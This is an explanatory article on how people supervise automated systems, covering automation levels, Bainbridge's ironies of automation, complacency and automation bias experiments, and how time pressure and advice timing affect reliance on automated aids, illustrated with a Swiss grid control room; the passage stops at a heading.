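# Human oversight of automated systems under time pressure and the design of shared monitoring displays

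## What does a person supervising an automated system do?

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person monitors the system and has the knowledge and authority to correct or stop it. Pilots oversee autopilots, reactor operators oversee protection systems, and air-defence crews oversee software that identifies and engages targets. More recently, people have begun to oversee AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have examined such jobs since the mid-twentieth century. They study how well an individual can watch a machine that is nearly always right, and what happens when only minutes or seconds remain to step in. They also study teams, especially the displays that several people in a control room watch at once.

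*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve articles on automation that mention oversight, and describes the overseer's role as supervising, monitoring and intervening. It adds that an overseer needs "epistemic access", enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing, and "causal power", the ability to change it. The ability to stop a system is of little use to someone who can't tell when to stop it. The European Union's AI Act likewise requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to learn its capabilities and limits, detect problems, avoid relying on it too much, and stop it if necessary.

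### A night shift in a grid control room

Swissgrid, the company that runs Switzerland's extra-high-voltage grid, keeps a small team on duty around the clock. Ferraro (2025), in *Electricity never stops flowing*, describes four hours of a night shift with three specialists at work. One tracks the overall situation and orders redispatch, changing how much particular power plants produce so that no line overloads. Another keeps generation equal to consumption. The third handles switching. Requests to take a line out of service reach the switching desk four weeks ahead, and the desk prepares a switching order. On the day, the engineers on the pylons rely on the control room to make sure the line is dead. The team did not have to respond to any major event during Ferraro's visit.

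Much of the work of keeping such a grid steady is automatic. The generators turn in step, and in Europe their rotation holds the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. When people draw more power than the plants deliver, the generators slow and the frequency falls. Load-frequency controllers make small corrections by measuring the deviation and signalling power plants to produce more or less. Ferraro explains in *24/7 for a stable grid* that a specialist on the night team manages these controllers, monitors frequency and voltage, and checks that energy exchange goes to plan.

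Engineers call this work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. In the strict sense, a computer "closes the loop" by measuring, acting and measuring again without waiting for a person, who sets the starting conditions and adjusts them occasionally. The looser sense also includes computers that only condense data for a display or turn an operator's command into detailed steps. The simplest example in the report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors.

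They break the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* lists diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis deserves its own place because it accounts for much of the difficulty under time pressure.

Planning starts well before monitoring. NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* describes how a team at Britain's national grid operator forecasts the day's demand more than 24 hours ahead and passes the forecast to the control room. The people on shift can then compare the real grid with the forecast.

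Suppose the frequency drops at two in the morning on the Swiss shift and, unusually, doesn't recover. The specialist first has to notice that this dip differs from the hundreds that the controllers correct on their own, and then diagnose the cause. A power station may have failed, a neighbouring country may have a problem, someone may have entered a wrong schedule, or the measurement may be faulty, and each calls for a different response. The specialist decides whether to buy more reserve power, ring the neighbouring control room or ask a colleague for redispatch, gives the order, and goes back to monitoring to see if it worked. Swissgrid says its operators settle such questions jointly with control rooms abroad and make important decisions within seconds.

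Two features of this work matter for nearly everything that can go wrong with it. First, the supervisor acts intermittently, with long gaps spent only watching and thinking. Second, as Sheridan and Hennessy point out, the supervisor of a complex system can't be aware of everything happening in it at once, and so depends on what the system selects and summarises.

### Approving an action and vetoing one

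Automated systems differ in what happens if the person does nothing. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) contains a ten-level scale for automating decisions. It runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts.

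These two levels are next to each other on the scale, but they differ in what happens when the specialist doesn't respond. Suppose software proposes a redispatch order while the specialist is on the phone. If the order needs approval, it waits until the specialist reads it. If the specialist only has a veto, the order goes out when the time expires, whether the specialist agreed with it, misread it or never saw it.

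Approval is often safer, but someone must handle every request, the process runs no faster than that person, and waiting can do damage if a line is about to overload. Approval also protects only to the extent that the person examines each request. It would not work for load-frequency control, where corrections come too often for a person to approve each one. The automatic controllers therefore work at about level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the human, and the specialist can only change their settings or take them out of service. Much of what people loosely call "human in the loop" is this kind of supervision.

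The air traffic report proposed that the more uncertain and risky an action's consequences are, the lower the level of automation should be. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable results, so a computer may do it. Giving an instruction to the aircraft itself should be less automated, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly. The rule is sensible, but it leaves open what to do when an action is both risky and urgent.

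### Which parts of the work the machine does

A single scale cannot show that a machine does much of one part of a task and none of another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. The hypothetical examples below show how each stage might look at the redispatch desk.

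| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | The specialist phones substations for readings | Sensors send the load on every line to the desk |
| Analysing it | The specialist works out which line may overload | Software predicts the loads and flags the line |
| Choosing an action | The specialist thinks of possible changes in production | Software recommends one change |
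| Carrying it out | The specialist rings the power plant | Software sends the order to the plant |

The degree of automation is how much of the whole task the machine does. It rises when the machine does more within a stage or when automation extends to a later stage.

The stage also affects what a failure looks like to the person watching. If the system gathers or analyses information incorrectly, the specialist has a false picture of the grid and may reason well from it. A faulty recommendation is easier to catch if the specialist still has the underlying readings and time to look at them. Once a machine has wrongly carried out an action, the specialist can only repair the result. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do and doesn't simply reduce their work.

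### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) deals mainly with chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge describes a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. These tend to be the rare and difficult cases, and the designer may have given little thought to helping operators handle them.

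The work left to the person is to check that the automation is functioning and to take over, or call someone, when it isn't. Taking over is hard because something has probably gone wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual. But manual skills fade without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

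Someone who has only been watching a process may also lack an up-to-date sense of it when they have to take over. An operator who controls the process by hand has this sense, which consists of predictions, decisions already made and things to do next. It takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Without it, a person who must act quickly acts on minimal information.

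Bainbridge argues that operators can't monitor a plant reliably, even if watching is their only job and others handle emergencies. She cites laboratory research on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. So the plant needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings at intervals doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

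Even a perfectly attentive person cannot check in real time that a computer is following fully specified rules correctly, because it works faster than a human and takes more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, yet the plant's owners may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. On the Swiss shift, the controllers might make up for the lost output of a slowly failing power plant by calling on reserves elsewhere, and the frequency would stay close to 50 hertz until the reserves ran out.

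Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training. Johnsen and Park (2025) still start from this argument when they discuss oil and gas, transport, and AI in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*.

Bainbridge's argument is stronger the less the operator has to do. Bainbridge acknowledged that frequent alarms would give operators plenty of experience in controlling the process, and the Swiss control room partly supports this. Thomas Marti, one of the specialists on the night shift, told Ferraro that redispatch was needed about once a year two decades ago and is now needed several times a day, largely because solar and wind power fluctuate. Operators at that desk therefore get plenty of practice at redispatch. But Marti has never faced the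 worst case in his long career, so Bainbridge's argument still fully applies to it. In that case, every available measure in Switzerland and abroad is exhausted and Swissgrid must intervene directly in the power plants.

Operators do more than watch passively. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, Roth reports a field study of two Canadian nuclear plants during normal operation. The researchers observed and interviewed 27 operators for over 200 hours, according to *Operator monitoring during normal operations*. The operators got rid of meaningless signals, made important ones stand out, and created information that the designers had not provided. Roth concluded that their monitoring was closer to problem-solving than to a vigilance task. So half an hour is a poor estimate of how long a skilled operator can stay engaged with a real plant, although an engaged operator may still miss a particular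 rare fault.

### Names for what goes wrong

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its risk warrants, so that the operator notices failures late or not at all. Suppose the balancing specialist, after months without trouble, glances at the controllers once an hour, and one of them freezes just after a glance. Whether this is complacency depends on the risk. An hourly check may be enough for a very reliable system whose failures are mild, and checking adds work. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that how much operators check depends on how trustworthy the system seems to them, which may differ from how trustworthy it is.

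*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias broadly, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. In research on pilots, the term has a narrower and more useful meaning, which is using an automated aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. This can lead to two kinds of error.

A supervisor makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, if the overload software on the Swiss shift lost the signal from one line and raised no alarm, a specialist who waited for an alarm would miss the climbing load, even though readings from the substations at either end showed it.

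A person makes a commission error when they follow wrong automated advice even though other available information contradicts it. Here the software might recommend a redispatch order that relies on a line the switching desk took out of service an hour earlier, and the specialist might issue the order even though the outage list shows that the line is out. If no information available in the room had contradicted the advice, following it would not have been a commission error.

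Complacency and automation bias overlap, since a person who rarely checks an automated system will also tend to miss what its alarms miss. Researchers long treated them separately, until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) combined them in a single model based on attention.

All these failures erode the knowledge usually called situation awareness. The standard definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A specialist who sees that a line is at 90% of its capacity has reached the first level. The second is realising that the line is so full because its neighbour is out for maintenance and it now carries both loads. The third is foreseeing that the line will overload around five o'clock, when trains and factories start up, which gives the specialist three hours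 to act. A person can reach the first level without reaching the others. Ferraro looked at the same screen as Gabriel Ackermann, who was balancing the grid that night, but understood only a fraction of it, even though Ackermann explained it in detail.

In a team, the knowledge also has to reach the people who need it. Shared situation awareness is the knowledge team members have in common about things that more than one of them needs to know. The maintenance outage is one of those things, because the switching desk arranged it and the redispatch desk has to plan around it. The three desks don't all need the names of the crew on the pylon, and sharing every such detail with them, on a display or in conversation, would mostly give them more to take in.

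## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on automation complacency, which used a simplified flight simulation on a desktop computer. Over four half-hour sessions, 40 participants kept a marker on a moving target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants were supposed to catch those themselves.

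The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either a high or a low level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. Participants caught 33% of the malfunctions the routine missed when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught nearly all the malfunctions, whether or not the reliability varied.

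That last result means the half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited can't fully explain why people miss failures. People kept catching failures when they had nothing else to do, and did worse when other tasks competed for their attention. But the routine also failed fairly often, which may have kept the people watching it in practice.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore made the automation fail only once per session. About half of the participants who were doing several tasks at once noticed the failure. One failure per session is closer to the Swiss night shift, but it is still far more than a grid operator would expect from the load-frequency controllers.

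### What an aid adds and what it takes away

Finding out whether the automation itself causes such misses requires comparing people who have it with people who don't, as Skitka did in a report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

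The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same events, so general carelessness can't account for the difference. The students without an aid had to watch the gauges all along, and they kept watching them during these six events.

Yet the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it. The aid did concentrate the first group's omissions on the events it did not flag. I would not call that a bad trade unless the aid tends to miss the unusual faults that do the most damage.

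The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. These commission errors are in some ways more striking than the omissions, because the instruction showed students where to look and the correct information was on the same screen.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. So a person can believe that an aid misses nearly a fifth of events and still not look for the ones it misses. Errors were more common among students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. They answered after the session, though, so some may just have been describing what they had noticed themselves doing.

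Students who thought the aid had given fewer wrong instructions also tended to make more commission errors. The errors could easily have led to their trust in the aid, rather than the other way round, because someone who obeys a wrong instruction without looking at the gauge never finds out that it was wrong.

### What uneventful checks teach

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain reduced checking mainly through attention. A person with several tasks attends to whichever one needs it. A target controlled with a joystick drifts as soon as the person ignores it, while the automated task seems to need no attention. Each check that finds nothing wrong makes the next one seem less worthwhile, so the person checks less. This usually causes no problems, so they check even less, without ever having to decide to stop. Only a failure would break this habit,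 but failures are rare and, by then, easy to miss.

This account fits the 1993 results well. With no competing task, operators have nothing else to attend to. With varying reliability, the automation does badly in every other ten-minute period, so checks find failures again. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simulated network of simple units that reproduces the basic complacency effect, as well as the benefits of varying reliability and of handing control back to the operator from time to time. A simulation like this can show that learning is enough to produce the pattern, but not that people learn in the same way.

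Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Even an outright failure may not make people use automation less. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes experiments by Riley in which people could choose whether to hand a task to an automated system. Students used the system no less after it failed, and in a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it throughout the failure.

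People also differ in how well they monitor automation. Gawron reports a study of 40 students in which those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at both monitoring an automated system and tracking manually. If they had only shifted attention from the automated task to the manual ones, their tracking should have been better. Complacency scores correlated strongly, at 0.709, with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses such as not noticing road signs. I suspect the complacency questionnaire partly measures inattentiveness.

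Wandering attention is a less convincing explanation when the person is looking straight at the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestion seems to have changed how the readers interpreted the image, since they had not turned to another task. They all saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions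 contributed to the effect.

Other experiments find that people follow bad advice much less often. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) tested people who searched for undersea threats with a good but imperfect detection aid. They accepted about 25% of its invalid cues, whereas participants in Skitka's study followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. People clearly don't follow bad advice at a fixed rate, so a percentage from one task can't be assumed to hold in another.

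### When skipping a check makes sense

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected in *Attention and complacency* that it can be rational to check a reliable system infrequently. Even someone who checks exactly as often as they should will miss some failures, so a miss alone doesn't prove complacency. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that the word is used "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the fault may lie in the design.

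A small calculation shows what they mean. Suppose the balancing specialist on the Swiss shift can spend two minutes comparing the controllers' frequency reading with a separate instrument. The check is worth making if

error probability × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of the check.

Suppose the probability that the reading is wrong is 0.001, the check would reveal an error with probability 0.8, and an undetected error would take 1,000 minutes to fix. The check then saves 0.001 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 0.8 minutes on average, but it takes two minutes, so it isn't worth making. If an undetected error would take 10,000 minutes to fix, the same check saves 8 minutes on average, so it is well worth making. The check breaks even when an undetected error would take 2,500 minutes to fix.

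A specialist who skips the check is complacent in the second case but not in the first, whether or not the reading turns out to be wrong.

Checking an automated system takes attention away from other tasks. This may also explain why participants in 1993 caught nearly everything when monitoring was their only task. They had almost nothing else to neglect, whereas people who also had to track a target let it drift somewhat each time they looked away. Time pressure would make each check more disruptive. The constant-reliability result is harder to explain this way, because some of those participants had an automated monitor that was consistently poor. Someone weighing the value of a check against the disruption to other tasks should have watched it closely.

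*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often an ideal operator would look at the automated task in a similar flight simulation. In this model, unlike in the calculation above, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, so their behaviour was not simply rational. But they became more efficient over time, whereas a growing habit of neglect should have made them less efficient.

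#### Not knowing the error rate

The calculation takes the error probability as given, but a real supervisor has to estimate it from experience, which is a poor guide when errors are rare. With the figures above, a specialist who made a thousand checks would have about a 45% chance of never finding an error. If the error probability were ten times lower, the chance would be about 92%. A thousand clean checks would therefore be unsurprising in either case. But with a loss of 10,000 minutes, checking saves more time on average than it takes only at the higher error probability.

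*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) examines the same problem in a model of people checking drafts written by AI. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below some small value, a person needs a run of error-free checks about as long as three divided by that value. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 3,000 checks, assuming each would have caught an error if there were one. Few people have that much evidence for the systems they have stopped checking.

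Lijo also calculates how much time is lost when a worker misjudges the AI's error rate. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten minutes to fix, but loses 600 minutes if it gets through. If errors are common enough that the worker still does some checking, a worker who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of work per task, but ends up about 33 minutes worse off once the extra errors are included. A worker who believes the AI errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes. When the error rate is in doubt, checking too much therefore wastes less time than checking too little. Lijo has tested the prediction on AI reviewers but not on people.

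More surprisingly, the model also implies that as long as checking is worthwhile at all, a worker who judges the error rate correctly lets through the same number of errors however good the AI is. If the AI improves, the worker checks less, and the two effects cancel out, so the work gets faster but no more accurate. Accuracy improves only once the AI is so reliable that the worker should stop checking altogether. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumptions about how long errors take to find, but it is a useful warning against expecting safety to improve as much as the automation does.

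Whether a check is worth making depends on whose loss is counted. If the specialist counts only their own time, hardly any check is worth making. A blackout harms the grid's customers far more than it harms the person on shift, so the employer has to decide how often staff should check and give them the time to do it.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific explanation. They argue that the concept replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour into measurable parts, that no observation could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. They want researchers to describe what people do rather than infer uncertain states of mind.

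The first charge partly applies to the 1993 experiment, which measured how many failures people detected and used poor detection as a sign of complacency. It is therefore circular to say that the participants missed the failures because they were complacent.

Accident investigations run the same risk. Aerossurance discusses a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005. The most common classification, "complacency and over familiarity", applied to 75% of them, so it does little to explain any particular case.

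One of the near misses happened near Doncaster in May 2015. A team had walked back from its work site along a line that was open to trains, without incident, and after lunch assumed that it could safely do so again. Everyone on the team agreed that complacency had played a part, but the earlier walk had taught them that the risk was small. For this reason, Innes-Jones, whose work the article describes, would drop the label "complacency" and ask whether people failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it.

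Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008. They argued that many experiments support the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They also argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and that each is distinct from performance. They rejected the charge that the concepts can't be falsified. Their reply defends these three concepts well, but complacency is not among them.

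Griffiths and colleagues found that when people trusted a highly automated system more than they usually did, they were slower to respond once they had to take over by hand. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) looked for the same effect and found that trust made no difference. This counts against the idea that measured trust predicts how people will perform. It also shows that a claim about trust can fail a test, which Dekker and Hollnagel doubted.

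Complacency can meet that standard too, if researchers measure how often people check the automation and compare that with how often the risk warrants checking, as the risk-based definition requires. A missed failure alone is not enough to call someone complacent.

### What training and varied reliability achieve

In a second experiment for NASA, Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of training with the same sort of imperfect aid. Students told they could verify its instructions made, on average, 3.84 commission errors out of a possible six. Those told they must verify them made 3.31. Those taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them made 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Neither showing the word "Verify" with every instruction nor adding a second crew member had an effect.

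None of the training reduced omission errors. I think this is because a wrong instruction can remind the student of the training, but there is no such reminder when the aid stays silent. To catch a problem the aid missed, the student would have to keep scanning the gauges the whole time while also using the joystick.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-trained group followed more than two wrong instructions out of six. But a short explanation reduced commission errors by about a third, which makes it worth giving.

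Varying the reliability had a much larger effect in the 1993 experiment, raising the share of missed faults that people caught from 33% to 82%. The obvious way to apply this finding is to make good automation less reliable at times, which could let more faults through. Suppose a monitor consistently detects 95 of every 100 faults. If the detection rates from the experiment carried over, a person would catch a third of the five it missed, and between three and four would get through. If the monitor instead alternated between detecting 95% and 55% of faults, it would miss 25 on average and the person would catch 82% of those. Four or five would then get through, so the plant would be slightly less safe even though the person was far more alert.

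Variation may also make an aid less useful when it is right. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people sorted shapes with automated cues. When they worked with one kind of aid at a time, valid cues made them more efficient, especially on difficult shapes. The extra gain on difficult shapes was less apparent when the experimenters randomly mixed reliable aid, unreliable aid and no aid.

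A more practical option is to leave the automation alone and make the person check it more often. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes this for software that sorts AI-generated security alerts and handles more of them itself when the human analyst is overloaded. The analyst would periodically have to review a sample of the alerts the software had handled. According to the paper, this would make the software behave like automation of variable reliability. I doubt it, because forced reviews change how often the analyst looks, not how often the software is wrong. They are closer to periodically returning control to the analyst. If nearly every case in the sample is correct, each review is also one more uneventful check, which on Parasuraman and Manzey's account leads the analyst to look less carefully. Including some known errors in the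 sample would give the analyst something to find.

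## How does time pressure change the way people use automated advice?

People under time pressure have less time to decide than a careful decision would take. Checking an automated aid takes time, so they will probably check it less and may accept bad advice that they would otherwise have caught. But people with time to spare often override good advice, and hurrying them might stop that. In experiments that limited how long people had to use an aid, each prediction held in some and failed in others.

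### Can the person beat the aid?

Many of these experiments ask people to detect something, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. The hit rate is the share of weapons the screener flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags they flag. A screener who flags 90% of all bags at random has an impressive hit rate and is useless, so researchers combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

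d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.282 and 10% becomes −1.282. The random screener flags 90% of the weapons and 90% of the harmless bags, so their d′ is zero.

Suppose an aid working alone flags 90% of weapons and 10% of harmless bags. Its sensitivity (d′) is 1.282 + 1.282, or about 2.56. A screener who sees the aid's advice but makes the final decision flags 80% of weapons and 12% of harmless bags, which gives a d′ of 0.842 + 1.175, or about 2.02. In a test with 100 weapons and 900 harmless bags, this screener finds ten fewer weapons than the aid alone and orders 18 more needless searches. The screener would do better to follow the aid every time, and a time limit too short to reconsider its advice might lead them to do so.

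Hurrying also makes people's own judgement worse, which counts against any gain from obeying. For a person who either follows the aid without thinking or ignores it, the change in accuracy is

When people have an automated aid, the net effect of time pressure on their accuracy is the gain from following the aid more often minus the loss from hurrying their own decisions. The gain is the extra share of cases in which they follow the aid, multiplied by the aid's lead over their unhurried accuracy. The loss is the share of cases they still decide alone, multiplied by the accuracy they lose by hurrying.

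Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time when unhurried and 70% when rushed, and follows an automated aid in 50% of cases when unhurried and 90% when rushed. If the aid is right 95% of the time, rushing raises overall accuracy from 87.5% to 92.5%. If the aid is right only 70% of the time, rushing lowers accuracy from 75% to 70%. If rushing doesn't make the person follow the aid more often, it lowers accuracy by five percentage points with either aid. This calculation is crude, since someone who combines the aid's advice with their own judgement can be more accurate than either alone, but it helps in interpreting the experiments.

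### When hurrying helps

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. Participants who were short of time depended on the aid more. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises related work by Rice and Keller, in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, people complied with the aid and did as well as it or better. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and found that time pressure helped less when the targets were easy. This makes sense, because someone who can spot the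 target unaided gains little from following the aid's advice.

People who rely on an automated aid under time pressure can keep relying on it when they have more time. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students completed two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who were under time pressure in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they had more time, because they kept following the aid.

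Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could overcome people's reluctance to use highly reliable aids. The drawback for human oversight is that a person who copies every recommendation catches none of the aid's mistakes, and those few mistakes may be serious.

### When people don't lean on the aid

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found no shift towards automated advice under time pressure. They gave some of their 45 novices 5 seconds to search each X-ray and the rest 10 seconds. Participants saw only a small window of the image at a time and moved the window with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much they searched. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time first indicated whether the bag contained a gun or knife.

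Participants were 90.4% accurate when they had ten seconds and 83.7% accurate when they had five. The shorter limit reduced accuracy at least as much with the aid as without it, and participants showed no sign of relying on the aid more when they had less time. Rieger and colleagues note that earlier experiments had set much stricter time limits. They add that participants had little reason to rely on this aid, since they were slightly more accurate without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%).

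That last explanation fits the unhurried participants better than the hurried ones. Averaged over trials with and without the aid, participants' sensitivity, on a measure closely related to d′, was 2.81 with ten seconds and 1.96 with five, while the aid alone scored 2.59. The participants with five seconds might therefore have gained by following the aid more. The gap is small in percentages, 83.7% against 85%, but a percentage counts a false alarm and a missed weapon as equally bad, and the aid raised eight false alarms for every weapon it missed.

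Hurried participants mostly erred by missing weapons. Their accuracy fell by 9.4 points on bags that contained one and by 4.0 points on harmless bags. They had become more reluctant to call a bag dangerous, though this may be partly because the researchers counted a bag as declared safe if a participant hadn't answered when the time ran out. Systems that give a person limited time to veto an action also treat no answer as approval.

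The hurried participants also did worse when the weapon was somewhere unusual. In 70% of the images with a weapon, it was in the same quarter of the picture. Participants were 4.8 points less accurate with weapons outside that quarter when they had five seconds, but equally accurate everywhere when they had ten. If people supervising a plant do the same, hurrying will reduce their accuracy most on unfamiliar faults, which Bainbridge thought make up most of the work automation leaves to people.

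### Advice before or after the person has looked

The aid in that experiment gave its advice before participants saw the bag. Rieger and Manzey compared giving advice before and after participants inspected the image themselves, in two luggage-screening experiments. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray, and some worked with a highly reliable aid, some with a less reliable one and some with none. When the advice came first, time pressure lowered performance with or without an aid. When the advice came after the participants' own inspection, time pressure lowered performance only for those who had no aid.

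Neither experiment in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) found that time pressure improved performance. Participants with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, and they agreed with many of its incorrect recommendations.

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure reduced people's sensitivity when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less when hurried and also when aided, which suggests that they followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. Yet their sensitivity with the aid stayed below the aid's own at both levels of time pressure, so they must still have overruled it often enough to hurt their performance.

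*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compares the two orders more directly. Its 316 participants solved puzzles in which they played doctors to sick aliens and chose medicines by applying written rules to a list of symptoms. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle, some saw it after giving a first answer that they could change, and some got none. Half worked with on-screen timers, including one that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle, although nothing happened if they overran.

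| | Accuracy: no timer, timer | Seconds per puzzle: no timer, timer | Bad advice followed: no timer, timer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

Accuracy gives half a point for a second-best medicine, and "bad advice followed" is how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when it was wrong or second-best. Some would have reached that answer anyway, so not all of these cases are automation bias. But the rate rose sharply, from 41% to 59%, with hardly any loss of accuracy. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 0.70, while hurried people working alone scored 0.51. An organisation that tracked only average accuracy would see little change while its staff caught fewer of the AI's errors.

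Showing the advice after a first answer limits the damage but takes longer. At the speeds in the table, a hurried person gets through about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with the advice first and about 22 with it afterwards. Showing the advice first is therefore better for clearing a queue of low-stakes decisions. When a single uncaught error does more harm than a slower queue, the extra 14 seconds per puzzle are probably worth taking.

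Delaying the advice may be worthwhile for only some people. Swaroop and colleagues separated participants who often followed bad advice from those who seldom did. Under time pressure, the first group scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came afterwards. The other participants were about equally accurate in either order, and faster with the advice first. This analysis was exploratory, but how often someone followed bad advice in the first half of the session predicted how often they did so in the second, so a system might learn which people should get advice later.

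The effect of a time limit also depends on which step it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and others in which people answered, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. Giving them less time before their first answer did not consistently make them rely on the advice more. Giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on it less, perhaps because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it.

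#### Thinking first takes time

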